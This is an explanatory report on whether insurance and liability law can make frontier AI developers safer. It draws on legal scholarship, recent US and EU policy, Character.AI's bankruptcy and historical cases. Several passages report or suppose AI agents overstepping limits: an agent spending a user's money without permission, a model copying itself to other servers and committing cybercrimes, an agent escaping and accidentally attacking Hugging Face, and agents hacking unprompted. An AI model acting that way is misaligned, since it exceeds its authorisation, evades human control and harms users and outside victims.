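An insurer that cannot tell careful developers from riskier ones may also lose the careful ones, a problem called adverse selection. Suppose one developer has a 0.5% yearly chance of a $500 million claim and another has a 1.5% chance. Their expected yearly losses are $2.5 million and $7.5 million. If the insurer charges both the average, $5 million before other costs, it overcharges the careful developer, which may leave. If it does, the insurer keeps the riskier developer and loses an average of $2.5 million a year.

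Insurers that predict losses poorly end up with too many underpriced customers, and either correct the mistake or go out of business, according to an article on insurance markets from the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank. That gives insurers a strong motive to investigate risks. But this pressure works much more slowly for rare disasters, because an insurer that charges far too little may collect premiums for decades before anything goes wrong.

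The opposite pattern, in which anxious people buy cover and overconfident people go without, could be worse for safety. Trout cites evidence of it from other insurance markets. Insurers then have safer customers than average and make good profits, but they have no influence over the most reckless people. Trout says it is unclear whether companies behave this way. If AI developers do, voluntary insurance would mostly reach those that need it least.

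### Whether insurers reduce risk overall

Moral hazard is compatible with two very different views of insurance as a form of regulation. The law professors Omri Ben-Shahar and Kyle Logue take the optimistic view in *Outsourcing Regulation* (2012). They argue that insurers often do a regulator's work, such as assessing harms and deciding which precautions are worth having, and may do it better. A condensed version from the Cato Institute adds that government regulators generally have no advantage in information and do not earn more for good results. Insurers have large databases of past losses, and a review of the paper in the online law journal Jotwell identifies competition as the main reason they try to reduce risk.

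Kenneth Abraham and Daniel Schwarcz reply in *The Limits of Regulation by Insurance* (2022) that most of what insurers do to reduce risk only offsets the risk that insurance itself adds. A deductible, for example, restores some of the caution that customers lose when they are insured. They think insurers seldom make customers safer than they would have been without insurance. Competition can also discourage insurers from trying, because once an insurer has paid to make a customer safer, a rival can offer that customer a lower price.

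Both sides accept that insurers sometimes reduce harm, but they disagree about how often. The information advantage that Ben-Shahar and Logue describe is weakest for frontier AI, where there are few past losses to put in a database and the developers employ most of the experts.

Trout, who works at the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, tries to work out when each side is right. He states in the paper that the company did not fund the research, and elsewhere that he finished it before joining.

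Trout's framework starts from how careful a company would be without insurance. If it already took the right amount of care, insurance could only make things worse or leave them unchanged. Insurance can improve safety when something has already pushed care too low and the insurer's efforts to raise it outweigh the moral hazard that insurance creates. Trout calls this a net regulatory effect.

### Which incentives insurance could correct

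The textbook explanation for why companies take too little care is that they are judgment-proof, meaning they couldn't pay for all the harm they might cause. Trout was surprised to conclude that this is not the main reason in the case of large AI developers. He asks whether they could pay a bill of $20 billion, which he estimates is about the most that commercial insurers could cover for one company. Alphabet, Microsoft, Meta and Amazon clearly could. He was less sure about Anthropic and OpenAI, but Anthropic has since become far richer.

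Insurance is limited to $20 billion, though, and a disaster could cost much more. In the $1 trillion example, a $20 billion policy would add only $100 million a year to the value of the safety measure, while the gap between the developer's interest and society's is more than $4 billion. Trout is right that insurance would do little about this gap, but the gap still exists.

He is more worried about competition. A developer that falls behind its rivals may lose its investors long before any disaster happens, so it has reason to spend on more capable models first. He cites a survey in which 70% of machine learning experts said that safety research deserved higher priority, but their opinion doesn't establish how much spending would be right.

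Trout concedes that fair premiums alone would not slow such a race, because each developer would face the same trade-off as before. To change that trade-off, insurers would have to impose conditions or pay for safety work themselves. Trout thinks they might, because an insurer does not care which of its customers wins.

Another problem with safety research is that competitors can use the results without paying for them. Suppose a $4 million project would reduce expected claims by $2 million at each of four developers. None of the four would fund it alone, and neither would an insurer that covered only one of them. An insurer that covered all four would save $8 million, so it should be willing to pay. Trout compares this to fire insurance, where an insurer that covers a whole neighbourhood gains more from one fireproof house than the owner does. Developers' reputations are linked in a similar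 way, since one developer's accident could turn the public against all of them.

Trout's last major reason is overconfidence. People tend to ignore very small risks, and start-up founders are more optimistic than most. The developer willing to move fastest may also underestimate the danger most. Insurers estimate risks for a living, and Trout argues that experience has taught them to charge more when they are unsure.

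Insurers can be badly wrong too. By his own account, they price a danger reasonably well once they have recognised it, but can suffer ruinous losses from one they never considered, as they did in the terrorist attacks of September 11, 2001. They would probably also be unprepared for an AI disaster of a kind nobody had imagined.

### Why accidents that harm outsiders matter most

Trout expects insurance to help most with catastrophes whose victims are not the developer's customers. His example is a model that copies itself to other servers during testing and commits serious cybercrimes before anyone shuts it down. The victims never chose to deal with the developer, so they could not have demanded a safer model or switched to another developer.

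Shavell (2005) points out that buyers who know a product is dangerous will pay less for it, which gives the seller a reason to improve it even without insurance. A chatbot that often invents facts, for example, loses business every day. Trout therefore thinks insurers can add little where accidents are small and frequent and mainly affect customers. He is less definite about a coding tool that introduces a bug and shuts down systems across the economy, because businesses may not be able to judge that risk before they buy.

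Rare disasters also give companies few chances to learn, and managers may have left before the consequences arrive. Insurance premiums make the company pay part of the cost this year.

Whether insurers would make the necessary effort depends on the kind of policy. They can cover a small new risk cheaply, wait for claims and adjust the price, but they cannot afford to learn that way from a catastrophe. People in the industry told Trout that policies with limits above roughly $100 million get much more attention. He also expects insurers to work harder when they specialise, when they have a few large customers instead of thousands of small ones, and when competitors cannot benefit from their work. Mutuals do best in his survey of past cases, because the customers own the insurer and keep the savings.

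Liability law can undermine the safety incentives that insurance creates. If a developer has to pay only when it was careless, its insurer can reduce claims by hiring better lawyers, without making anything safer. An insurer that covered the whole industry might even prefer to keep safety standards low, because courts often judge carelessness by comparing a company with its competitors. Harm that appears many years later is also difficult to cover, since the policy may have ended and the company may no longer exist.

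Trout's conditions are demanding, and the market does not meet them by itself. Insurers would work hardest if they sold policies with very high limits for catastrophic harm, but these are the policies they are least willing to sell. Trout accepts this and proposes that governments require a few leading developers to carry such cover.

### What a crude price can do

Daniel Schwarcz and Josephine Wolff, who have studied the failures of cyber insurance, doubt that insurers will be able to price the technical risks of individual AI companies. They expect premiums to depend on easily checked facts, such as a company's size and the industries that use its products. A careful developer and a careless one of the same size and with similar customers would then pay the same premium, and neither could lower it by adding a safeguard.

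Trout replies that even a crude price restrains the scale of activity. If an insurer charged by the number of hours a developer's AI agents ran, doubling the hours would double the premium, so the developer would have to count part of the added danger as a cost of expanding. Insurers can also require a basic safeguard without knowing exactly how much it reduces the risk, as cyber insurers do when they require customers to use more than a password to log in.

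In Shavell's model, when insurers cannot observe care, compulsory full cover leads companies to take up a risky activity only if it is worth its full cost, including the expected harm. But it also removes their reason to carry out that activity carefully. A price that does not vary with care could therefore make the industry smaller and each remaining operation more dangerous. Total harm could rise or fall, depending on which effect was larger.

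For a leading developer, both effects would be slight at the limits insurers might offer. Trout doubts that the ordinary market would supply much more than $500 million of cover. At its revenue rate in the first half of 2026, Anthropic would earn the $40 million premium in less than 11 hours. A $20 billion policy at the same 8% rate would cost $1.6 billion a year, or about 5% of Anthropic's revenue, which might well affect how widely it deployed a model.

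## When would an AI developer have to pay for a disaster?

An AI developer would have to pay for a disaster if victims sued, a court found it legally responsible for their losses, and it still had the money. In the United States this is most likely when its system injures people or damages property and an affordable safeguard would have prevented the harm. It is much less likely when a criminal misuses the system, or when the victims lose only income.

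### Why a price needs a legal bill

A liability insurer pays only what its customer owes, so it bases its price on the expected legal bill for a disaster, not on the total harm. Suppose a developer's models have a one-in-a-thousand chance each year of causing $10 billion of harm, or $10 million a year on average. If courts would make the developer pay for a quarter of the harm, its legal bill averages $2.5 million a year. A safeguard that removed the whole risk for $5 million a year would be well worth it for society, but it would cost the developer twice as much as it saved in legal bills.

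Potential victims can buy their own insurance. A hospital might have a policy that pays out when its computers fail, whoever is at fault. But the hospital's insurer has no contract with the AI developer, so it cannot charge the developer more or inspect its safeguards. It could sue the developer to get its money back, but it would face the same legal obstacles the hospital would.

### What a claimant has to prove

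Most claims for accidental harm fall under tort law, which lets injured people sue for compensation. *How Should AI Liability Work? (Part II)*, an article in the newsletter Hyperdimensional, points out that no US law shields software from such claims. In a negligence case, the claimant must show that the developer owed them a duty of care and breached it, and that the breach caused a kind of loss that the law compensates.

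Duty is often the easiest of these to establish when someone is hurt. According to an article on the legal site Lawfare, a company owes reasonable care to everyone whose body or property its activities foreseeably put at risk. This duty does not depend on a contract, so people who have never used the developer's product can still sue.

To decide whether a company breached its duty, courts often ask whether a precaution would have cost less than the harm it was expected to prevent. Under that test, a developer would be negligent if it left out a safety measure that costs $150 million a year and prevents $500 million of expected harm. But the claimant has to prove those figures, mostly from the developer's own records. RAND's *U.S. Tort Liability for Large-Scale Artificial Intelligence Damages*, a 2024 primer by Ketan Ramakrishnan, Gregory Smith and Conor Downey, warns that developers increase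 their risk of liability if they fall behind the industry's leading safety practices. If a rival already uses a safeguard, the claimant can cite that as evidence that the precaution was practical.

A claimant could also sue under product liability law, but would have to show that the product had a defect in its design, manufacture or warnings, and that the defect caused the injury. In many states, a claimant who alleges a design defect must also show that a safer design was feasible. That may be difficult with a large AI model, because even its developer may not know which part of its training produced a dangerous answer.

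Courts have also had to decide whether an AI system is a product. Megan Garcia sued Character.AI, a company whose users talk to chatbots that play characters, after her 14-year-old son killed himself. In May 2025 a federal judge in Florida ruled that the app was a product for her claims about its design, but not for her claims about ideas expressed in the conversations. The judge also declined, at that early stage, to treat the chatbot's output as protected speech. The company agreed to settle Garcia's case and four others in early 2026, according to CNN's *Character.ai files for bankruptcy following lawsuits alleging ties to teen suicides* (2026), so no appeal court reviewed the ruling.

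### When a user or an agent comes in between

Developers rarely cause harm alone, because somebody else usually chooses the model's task, connects it to other software and decides how closely to watch it. A jury can divide the blame, as one in Miami did in August 2025 over a fatal crash involving Tesla's Autopilot driving system. The driver had looked away from the road to find his phone. The jury assigned Tesla a third of the responsibility, which made it liable for about $43 million of the $129 million in compensation. It also ordered Tesla to pay $200 million in punitive damages, which are meant to punish a defendant rather than compensate a victim. The trial judge refused to overturn the verdict in February 2026.

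AI agents, which carry out tasks with little supervision, make this division harder. ARI's *The Stick the Carrot and the Net* (2025) describes reports that OpenAI's agent Operator spent a user's money without permission. That user had chosen to use Operator, but a stranger harmed by a customer's agent would have to work out whether the model, the customer's software or the instructions were to blame. *Trump's AI Liability Push Opens Blame Game for Models Gone Rogue* (Eastland, 2026) reports that there are few precedents on who pays or how careful developers must be. But in the Medicare breach, OpenAI had built the agent and set it to work itself, so it could hardly have blamed a customer.

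### When a criminal causes the harm

A company may also owe damages for carelessly helping someone else commit a crime, usually if the crime was foreseeable. Courts apply this idea unevenly. After terrorists bombed the World Trade Center in 1993, its owner sued companies that made the fertiliser used in the bomb, arguing that they could have sold a version that would not explode. A federal appeals court rejected the claim in 1999, finding that the makers had no duty to prevent such a crime and that the bombers' actions were too far removed from the sale.

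An AI developer would find it harder than a fertiliser company to say that it had not foreseen the danger. Frontier developers test whether their models could help someone make a biological weapon, and publish frameworks that discuss the possibility. They can also monitor how people use the models they run on their own servers, which a fertiliser company cannot do with its product after a sale. These differences should help claimants. According to the RAND primer, though, there will be considerable uncertainty over liability for third-party misuse, and courts in different states will reach different answers.

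### When victims lose only money

American courts usually refuse compensation for purely economic loss, meaning income lost without any injury or property damage. Otherwise a single accident could lead to claims from almost everyone who did business nearby. In 2019 California's Supreme Court applied this rule to a huge gas leak near Los Angeles. Local businesses had lost customers when thousands of residents moved out, but they could not recover the lost income because the gas had not damaged their property.

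A victim can sometimes recover its losses despite the rule if it has a contract or a special relationship with the company at fault. In July 2024 a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed computers around the world, and Delta Air Lines cancelled about 7,000 flights. A Georgia judge ruled in May 2025 that Delta, a CrowdStrike customer, could pursue a claim for gross negligence. An airport shop that lost sales because of the cancellations, but wasn't a CrowdStrike customer, would have had a much weaker case.

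This gap could be very large for AI. If an AI agent disabled a payment network for a week, most of the damage might be lost sales, and the developer might owe compensation for only a small part of it. An insurer could then charge the developer a low premium even though the disaster would be extremely costly to everyone else.

### The US government's reliance on lawsuits

The Trump administration has rejected new AI safety rules and says existing liability law will work better. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told Congress in September 2026 that the best guarantee of safety is that "the creators are liable for what they build and generate" (Stanciuc, 2026, *Trump's AI liability push leaves rogue-agent blame unclear*). On October 9 the White House's new Super Intelligence Force told developers to disclose incidents immediately and remedy any harm. Eastland reports that the Force did not specify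 any consequences for those that didn't.

Existing law may not support this plan. The main federal hacking statute requires intent, which is hard to prove when an agent breaks into a computer without anyone telling it to. Stanciuc reports that Gabriel Weil, a law professor at the University of Houston, warned that an agent might do something a person would be prosecuted for and leave nobody legally responsible. Victims might still sue for negligence, but they would face the problems of shared blame and economic loss.

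Members of Congress have proposed several changes. One bill, from Senators Josh Hawley and Chris Murphy, would make operators and developers of AI agents civilly and criminally liable for hacking (Graham, 2026, *AI firms should be held liable for their models' actions, lawmakers say*). Stanciuc explains that developers would be liable if they failed to put reasonable limits on their models' hacking abilities, so the bill would still require proof of fault.

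The CLAIM Act, which Representative Lori Trahan released as a draft in October, goes further. It would make developers pay for harm even if they had taken reasonable care, and would make it easier for third parties to sue them (Wu, 2026, *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal*). This would help the stranger harmed by a customer's agent, who now has to prove that somebody was careless.

Senate negotiators, including the majority leader, John Thune, were considering a third approach, according to *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026). Developers would have a duty of care to design their products to prevent catastrophic risks, and the government could block the release of an unsafe model. Nobody had published the bill's text by mid-September. The bill would also override state AI laws, and because most tort law is state law, a broadly worded override could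 remove some claims that victims can already bring.

In a July 2024 letter about SB 1047, a California safety bill that the governor later vetoed, Anthropic wanted the state to hold companies responsible for catastrophes they caused instead of enforcing detailed rules beforehand. It also wanted courts to consider the quality of a company's safety plan. According to *Anthropic slams the brakes on AI development (again). Should we be worried?* (Sellers, 2026), the company was also asking for mandatory checks on AI by November 2026.

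### The European Union

The EU has made product liability claims easier, but the European Commission announced in February 2025 that it would withdraw a separate proposal, the AI Liability Directive, which would have helped victims prove that a company's carelessness caused their harm.

The revised Product Liability Directive applies to products sold from December 9, 2026. It explicitly covers software, including AI. Victims have to prove that a defect caused their loss, but not that the company was careless. Courts can order companies to hand over evidence, and can presume a defect or a causal link when technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult. But only individuals can claim, for death, injury, damaged property or lost personal data, so a business cannot recover lost income under the directive.

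### Negligence or strict liability

Under strict liability, a company pays for the harm it causes even if it was careful. US courts already apply this rule to abnormally dangerous activities such as blasting with dynamite. Weil argues in *Your AI Breaks It?* that developing frontier AI belongs in the same category.

The choice between negligence and strict liability matters most for risks that remain after a developer has taken every precaution a court would expect. Under negligence, the developer owes nothing if one of those risks leads to an accident, so it has no financial reason to ask whether it should have trained the model at all. Under strict liability, it has to pay for these accidents too, so it has a reason to count the remaining danger as a cost and to take useful precautions that outsiders don't know about.

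The legal scholars van der Merwe, Ramakrishnan and Anderljung think tort law should play a smaller part, mainly filling gaps until governments introduce proper regulation. Weil (2024), in *Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance*, replies that liability deals directly with the central problem, that developers impose risks on other people. But he concedes in an article for the Institute for Law & AI that liability cannot deal with every danger. For example, if one developer's progress leads its rivals to rush, no court could sensibly make the first developer pay for accidents the others cause.

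Liability could also make developers less willing to look for problems. Ramakrishnan argues in the *Yale Journal on Regulation* that the threat of lawsuits discourages them from investigating new risks and disclosing what they find, even though society relies on them to do both. Strict liability should reduce this effect slightly, because claimants don't have to prove carelessness, but they could still use an internal memo about a danger to help show what caused the harm.

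Strict liability doesn't help much when the harm exceeds everything the developer owns. Weil's *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence* argues that most of the expected harm from AI comes from disasters of this kind, for which compensation would not be feasible. He calls these risks uninsurable.

### Punitive damages for near misses

Weil proposes charging developers for a catastrophe before it happens, through lawsuits over smaller accidents. If an AI system caused harm that a court could compensate, and the accident showed that something far worse could have happened, the court would add punitive damages for the larger risk. According to *How Technical AI Safety Researchers Can Help Implement Punitive Damages*, the aim is for developers to expect to pay roughly as much in damages as the harm they expect to cause.

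In simplified form, the extra award is

D = U / q

where U is the expected harm from the uninsurable disaster, and q is the chance that the system causes a smaller accident that leads to a successful claim. Suppose a model has a one-in-100,000 chance of causing $10 trillion of harm, so U is $100 million. It also has a 1% chance of a related accident that costs its victims $50 million. The court would award $10 billion in punitive damages, 200 times the victims' loss. The developer, facing a 1% chance of paying $10 billion, would treat the risk as a $100 million cost when it decided whether to release the model.

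Hugging Face itself stopped OpenAI's accidental attack, so its losses may have been small. Under Weil's scheme, a court would also consider what the escape revealed about the chance of a far more damaging loss of control, and make OpenAI pay damages for that risk.

A court would struggle to estimate that chance. In the example, a disaster probability of one in a million would cut the award to $1 billion, and one in 10,000 would raise it to $100 billion. Experts could easily disagree by that much. Weil hopes technical safety researchers can lay the groundwork for better estimates. Current law in effect charges nothing for the uncollectable part of the harm, which is surely the wrong amount too.

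Judges may not want to make such awards. States generally reserve punitive damages for malicious or reckless conduct, which would exclude many accidents at well-run companies. Weil acknowledges in *Tort Law Can Play an Important Role in Mitigating AI Risk* that current law greatly limits punitive damages and wants to make them more widely available. He admits his proposals are controversial, but says most critics doubt either that AI poses a catastrophic risk or that the proposals could pass.

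The US Constitution is probably a bigger obstacle. The Supreme Court said in 2003 that few punitive awards of ten or more times the compensation would be acceptable. In the example, an award of nine times the victims' $50 million would be $450 million, so the developer would expect to pay $4.5 million for a risk valued at $100 million. In 2007 the Court ruled that juries may not punish a company for harming people outside the lawsuit, and that would include nearly everyone at risk from an AI catastrophe.

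Weil's supporters could point to a 1993 case in which the Supreme Court upheld an award more than 500 times the actual loss, partly because the defendant's scheme could have done much more damage. A statute with a published formula would also give companies fair warning, which was one of the Court's concerns in later cases. But Congress cannot override a constitutional limit, so the full proposal would need a sympathetic Court.

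Developers might also prevent the small accidents without preventing the catastrophe. In the example, a filter that stopped only the $50 million accident would save the developer an expected $100 million in punitive damages without making the larger disaster any less likely. Weil accepts that this is a real danger, but replies that the formula should give heavy weight to how strongly the two risks are correlated, so that an accident leads to a large award only if preventing it would also make the catastrophe less likely.

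Weil concedes that his scheme would not work well for catastrophes that may come without any smaller accident first. An economic model by Chen et al. partly supports the proposal. In their model, making companies pay damages greater than the actual harm in ordinary accidents can discourage them from giving AI too much autonomy. But when companies can do research aimed specifically at reducing extreme risks, liability alone cannot produce the best outcome, and regulation that limits those risks can do better.

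### Character.AI's bankruptcy

Punitive damages deter only a company that can pay them. Character.AI, which investors had valued at $1 billion in 2023, filed for bankruptcy on October 12, 2026, with $50 million to $100 million in assets, according to CNN. Garcia and other families had accused it of contributing to suicides and self-harm, or exposing their children to sexual content.

Character.AI might have failed even without the lawsuits. Bot Mutiny's *Character.AI Files for Chapter 11 in Delaware* (2026) reports that the company blamed high costs as well as "potential litigation related liabilities and regulatory engagement". By August it was losing $8 million to $9 million a month and had spent $56.1 million on computing power since January.

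Character.ai expects to raise a little over $52 million by selling its assets. According to its announcement, *Character.ai Announces Successful Completion of Section 363 Sales Auction* (2026), a buyer called Smirks and Pangs bid more than $32 million in cash and other consideration for the platform, and Disney will pay $20 million to license some of the company's intellectual property and buy certain other assets. Only $24.7 million of the larger bid is cash, according to The News International's *Character.ai sells app and ongoing business for $24.7M cash in bankruptcy auction* (2026). The bankruptcy court plans to consider both sales on December 7 and 8. Bot Mutiny's *Character.AI Chat Sale* (2026) reports that 42 attorneys general oppose the plan because it would transfer users' private chats. If they block it, there may be less money to distribute.

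The company is asking to sell its assets "free and clear" of claims, according to its *Chapter 11 Update and Transaction Notice* (2026). If the court agrees, people with claims against the old company will generally have to seek payment from the sale proceeds, not from the new owner. Under bankruptcy law, lenders that hold collateral are paid first, then the costs of the case and certain priority debts such as some wages and taxes. Ordinary creditors, who would usually include suppliers and families with unpaid claims, share what remains.

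Nobody knows yet how much the families will recover. Bot Mutiny found no explanation in the early court filings it reviewed of how the company would treat the lawsuits. If, for example, $20 million remained for ordinary creditors with $200 million of valid claims, they would get 10 cents on the dollar, so a family with a $5 million judgment would receive $500,000. Any liability insurance could add to that, as could a wealthier defendant. Garcia also sued Google, which had rehired Character.AI's founders, and the Florida judge let claims against Google go ahead.

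The lawsuits may still have made the product safer. CNN reports that after families began suing, the company added links to mental health resources and stopped under-18s from having open-ended conversations with its chatbots. These changes came after the deaths, and they can't be credited to the lawsuits alone, because regulators and senators were pressing the company at the same time.

The largest developers could easily pay claims of this size. Anthropic had $131 billion before its share sale, about 2,500 times what Character.AI expects to raise. Losing a hundred lawsuits at $100 million each would have used less than 8% of that money. For accidents on this scale, proving the case is a bigger concern for victims of a rich developer than collecting the award.

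If a disaster bankrupted Anthropic, other creditors would seek payment alongside the victims. The company has promised to buy roughly $800 billion of computing power. If it broke those contracts, its suppliers could claim their losses, and they would usually rank equally with the victims.

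## Has insurance made other dangerous industries safer?

Insurance has made some dangerous industries safer, mainly where insurers could easily check the precautions that mattered. The best evidence comes from underground fuel tanks in Michigan, which leaked less after their owners had to buy insurance priced according to risk. Factories and nuclear plants also became safer while insurers were inspecting them, but other changes could explain much of the improvement. For many years cyber insurance did much less to improve security, and compulsory car insurance may have increased road deaths.

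### Fire and electricity

Fire insurers have shaped building rules for centuries. When Philadelphia grew rapidly in the 1700s, insurers there encouraged people to build in brick and helped improve firefighting equipment, according to Trout. After electricity brought new hazards, insurers paid to develop safety standards and a system for certifying equipment.

Allen describes how insurers promote fire safety in the United States today. The National Fire Protection Association, which fire underwriters founded in 1896, writes model safety codes, and state and local governments turn them into law. Insurers then grade how strictly each community enforces its codes and use the grades to set prices, so residents of a town that stops inspecting buildings can expect to pay more for insurance. It is hard to say how many fires insurers prevented, because cities were also improving their water supplies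 and fire brigades.

### Underground fuel tanks

Petrol stations store fuel in underground tanks. Older tanks, made of bare steel, slowly rust and leak into groundwater. In the late 1980s the US government required tank owners to have at least $1 million of cover for cleaning up leaks and compensating anyone harmed by them. Michigan, Illinois and Indiana each created a fund to provide it. Owners paid a small flat fee, typically about $100 a year per tank, whether the tank was new or decades old. Fuel taxes paid for most of the rest.

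By the mid-1990s the Michigan and Illinois funds had run out of money. Illinois raised its fuel tax and kept its fund going, but Michigan closed its fund to new claims, and from July 1995 its tank owners had to buy private insurance. *Risk-Based Pricing and Risk-Reducing Effort* (Yin, Kunreuther and White, 2011) compared leaks in the three states before and after Michigan's change.

Private insurers based their prices on a tank's age, material, construction and history of leaks. In 1997 a station with three new fibreglass tanks could get cover for $825 to $1,350 a year. One insurer refused to cover three unprotected steel tanks from 1975, and two others charged $3,800 and $5,610. These prices made some precautions profitable. A double-walled tank cost up to $3,000 more than a single-walled one but saved the owner more than $5,300 in premiums over 30 years, discounted to the date of purchase.

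Insurers could check most of this without monitoring anyone's behavior. Records show a tank's age and construction, and an owner who hid an earlier leak risked losing coverage.

| | Leaks per 100 sites a year, 1990–94 | Leaks per 100 sites a year, 1996–2003 | Fall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Michigan | 6.51 | 2.56 | 61% |
| Illinois | 5.23 | 2.82 | 46% |
| Indiana | 3.62 | 1.84 | 49% |

Leaks fell everywhere, partly because federal rules required owners to protect or replace old tanks by the end of 1998. But Michigan's rate fell by 1.53 more leaks per 100 sites than Illinois's. Across about 26,000 sites, that comes to roughly 400 fewer leaks a year, or 3,200 over eight years. Yin and colleagues estimate that this saved about $400 million in clean-up costs.

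The estimate depends on how one compares the two states. Michigan started with more leaks, so it had more room to improve. If its rate had dropped by the same percentage as Illinois's, it would have reached about 3.5 leaks per 100 sites. The actual rate of 2.56 was 27% lower. That is still a large effect, about 2,000 fewer leaks over the eight years instead of 3,200.

Yin and colleagues also tested other explanations. The share of sites in use fell by almost the same amount in Michigan as in Illinois, so faster station closures in Michigan are unlikely to explain the result. Failing to report a leak could cost an owner $11,000 a day, and inspectors tested the ground whenever an owner removed a tank. The penalty and the inspections gave privately insured owners reason not to hide leaks to avoid higher premiums. Some Michigan owners may have hurried to report old leaks before the state fund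 closed, which would have inflated the earlier leak count, but the study leaves out 1995, the year of the switch, and no single year accounts for the result. Michigan also had fewer leaks than Illinois in most later years, even though its tanks were older.

This is strong evidence that pricing by risk works better than a flat fee. It doesn't show that insured owners were more careful than uninsured ones would have been, because everyone in the study had cover. The state funds had given owners little reason to prevent leaks, and officials rarely refused to pay those who broke the technical rules. Private insurers may have partly undone harm the state funds had caused, which Abraham and Schwarcz say is what insurers usually do.

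There is still a good argument that going without insurance would have been worse. Yin, Pfaff and Kunreuther (2011), in *Can Environmental Insurance Succeed Where Other Strategies Fail?*, point out that small firms can escape a large fine by declaring bankruptcy, and that firms ignore rules on how to manage their risks. An insurer collects its premium before anything leaks, so the owner can't avoid paying it by going bankrupt later.

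### Workers' compensation

In the 19th century, an American worker who sued over an injury from a machine usually had to prove that the employer had been careless. Employers could often defeat the claim by blaming the worker or a colleague, or by arguing that the worker had accepted the danger. During the 1910s most states replaced these lawsuits with workers' compensation, under which employers paid fixed benefits for injuries at work regardless of fault. Most employers had to buy insurance or prove that they could pay.

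Insurers could no longer save much money by arguing about blame, so they had more reason to prevent injuries. They sent inspectors and safety engineers into factories and based many employers' premiums on past injuries or the safety equipment installed. Trout calls the laws remarkably successful and reports that improvements in technology and safety practices halved injury rates between 1926 and 1945.

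Insurance can't explain all of that fall. Factories were also replacing their machinery in those years, unions were gaining strength, and governments were tightening labour laws. The period also began more than a decade after most states had moved liability to employers, so the fall can't show the immediate effect of that change.

Studies that compare states according to when they adopted the laws have found more mixed results. Some found that deaths from machinery in factories fell, but the economic historian Price Fishback found that fatal accidents in coal mines rose. A likely reason is that miners worked in small groups spread out underground, where they were hard to supervise. An inspector could see whether a factory saw had a guard, but not whether a miner had propped up the roof before digging. Miners' pay also depended on how much coal they dug, so more generous benefits may have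 made them more willing to take risks to dig more.

### Nuclear power

Nuclear power is the closest of these cases to frontier AI, because one accident could cost far more than any insurer would agree to pay. Power companies were largely unwilling to build reactors without affordable cover, so in 1956 a group of insurers formed American Nuclear Insurers (ANI), which pools their money to cover harm to the public. The Price-Anderson Act of 1957 required plants to carry insurance and made clear who would pay after an accident.

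ANI's engineers inspect each plant and give it an Engineering Rating Factor, which can add a surcharge to its premium. According to Trout, these ratings tend to agree with reports from the government regulator, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC). They also match a usually private safety index from the industry-run Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO). This suggests that ANI's engineers can tell safer plants from more dangerous ones, although they may have been relying partly on the regulator's findings.

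ANI also examines designs for new plants. In WTW's *Evaluating risk for advanced nuclear* (2026), an insurance broker interviews one of ANI's engineering directors and says that this work "quietly determines whether projects move forward".

A second insurer, Nuclear Electric Insurance Limited (NEIL), is a mutual owned by the power companies. At first it paid for replacement electricity when an accident shut a plant for more than six months, according to a 1981 report for the NRC. Because its members pay for one another's accidents, each has a financial reason to want the others to be careful.

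The Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) gets some of its influence from the insurer NEIL. Power companies created INPO in 1979, after a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down. INPO sends teams of experts to inspect and rate plants. NEIL requires its members to belong to INPO and considers the ratings when it sets premiums, so a poor rating can raise a company's premiums. Jack Devanney, a critic of nuclear regulation, objects that INPO belongs to the plant owners and not to the insurers. He argues that it has become bloated because it has no competitors, and that the large power companies that control it have little wish to help new companies.

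#### How well insurers estimated the danger

Nuclear insurers had almost no past accidents to learn from, but their early risk estimates seem to have been more accurate than the government's. The Rasmussen Report, a major government study from 1975, put the chance of a meltdown at about one in 20,000 for each year a reactor runs. According to Trout, who cites the 1981 NRC report, insurers' premiums implied a chance of about one in 400 of serious damage to a reactor's core. A 1992 review found that the actual accident rate was closer to the insurers' figure.

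Researchers worked out the figure of one in 400 from premiums, so insurers did not necessarily believe it themselves. Wood's *Nuclear Liability After Three Mile Island* shows how the method works. In 1973 insurers charged $1,000 for each extra $1 million of liability cover at the highest level they sold. About 42% of that went on expenses, which left $580 for claims. An insurer would therefore break even only if the chance of paying out the $1 million was no more than 580 in a million, or about one in 1,700, each year.

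That is very different from one in 400, partly because the two figures describe different events. A reactor's core can be badly damaged without much harm to anyone outside the plant, as happened at Three Mile Island, where claims from the public came to about $25 million. Wood calculates that insurers' premiums implied a one in 1,060 chance of an accident of that size, while the government study implied one in 33,000. American reactors had run for a total of only about 500 reactor-years when the Three Mile Island accident happened.

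The insurers had therefore underestimated the risk by a factor of about two, and the government by a factor of 66. A single accident isn't enough to establish the true rate, but it makes the government's estimate of one in 33,000 very hard to believe.

Wood warns that premiums can also mislead. If insurers add a charge for uncertainty, or face too little competition, the accident probability calculated from their premiums will be higher than their own estimate. The calculation also doesn't measure the risk of disasters that cost more than the policy limit, which was then $95 million. The NRC report raised similar doubts about its own estimates, and suggested that a range would be precise enough if its highest figure was ten times its lowest.

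#### Whether insurers made plants safer

Serious safety incidents at American nuclear plants have fallen by more than 90%, and Trout gives insurers much of the credit. The improvement itself is hard to dispute, since American reactors have run for more than 4,000 reactor-years since 1979 without another meltdown. A rate of one meltdown per 400 reactor-years would have produced about ten.

The insurers' share of the credit is much less certain. ANI had been covering plants for over 20 years when Three Mile Island happened. Within a few years of the accident, the NRC tightened its rules, the industry created INPO, and NEIL began selling cover. Every American plant went through these changes at about the same time, so there is no group of uninsured plants to compare them with. *Insurance and the public–private management of risk* (Gudgel, 2023) treats nuclear insurance as a partnership between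 the government, insurers and power companies, which seems fairer than crediting any one of them.

Power companies also had a strong reason of their own to avoid accidents, because a meltdown destroys an expensive plant. *Coping with nuclear power risks*, from the industry's Electric Power Research Institute, argues that the companies' interest in safety generally matches the public's. An AI developer may have less to lose, because its model would still work after helping someone attack a power grid.

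### Car insurance

Car insurers have made driving safer. They paid for the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, a research body that dates from 1959. According to Allen, its crash-test ratings have long influenced how carmakers design their vehicles. Insurers also lobbied for laws requiring airbags. Monitoring helps too. Trout cites a study of American drivers who let their insurer track their driving in return for a possible discount. They were safer than average to begin with, and became 30% safer while the insurer monitored them.

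But most insurers have not been able to watch their customers drive, and there is evidence that insurance makes some people less careful. *The Effect of Automobile Insurance and Accident Liability Laws on Traffic Fatalities* (Cohen and Dehejia, 2003) covers all 50 states and Washington, DC, from 1970 to 1998, when many states were making insurance compulsory.

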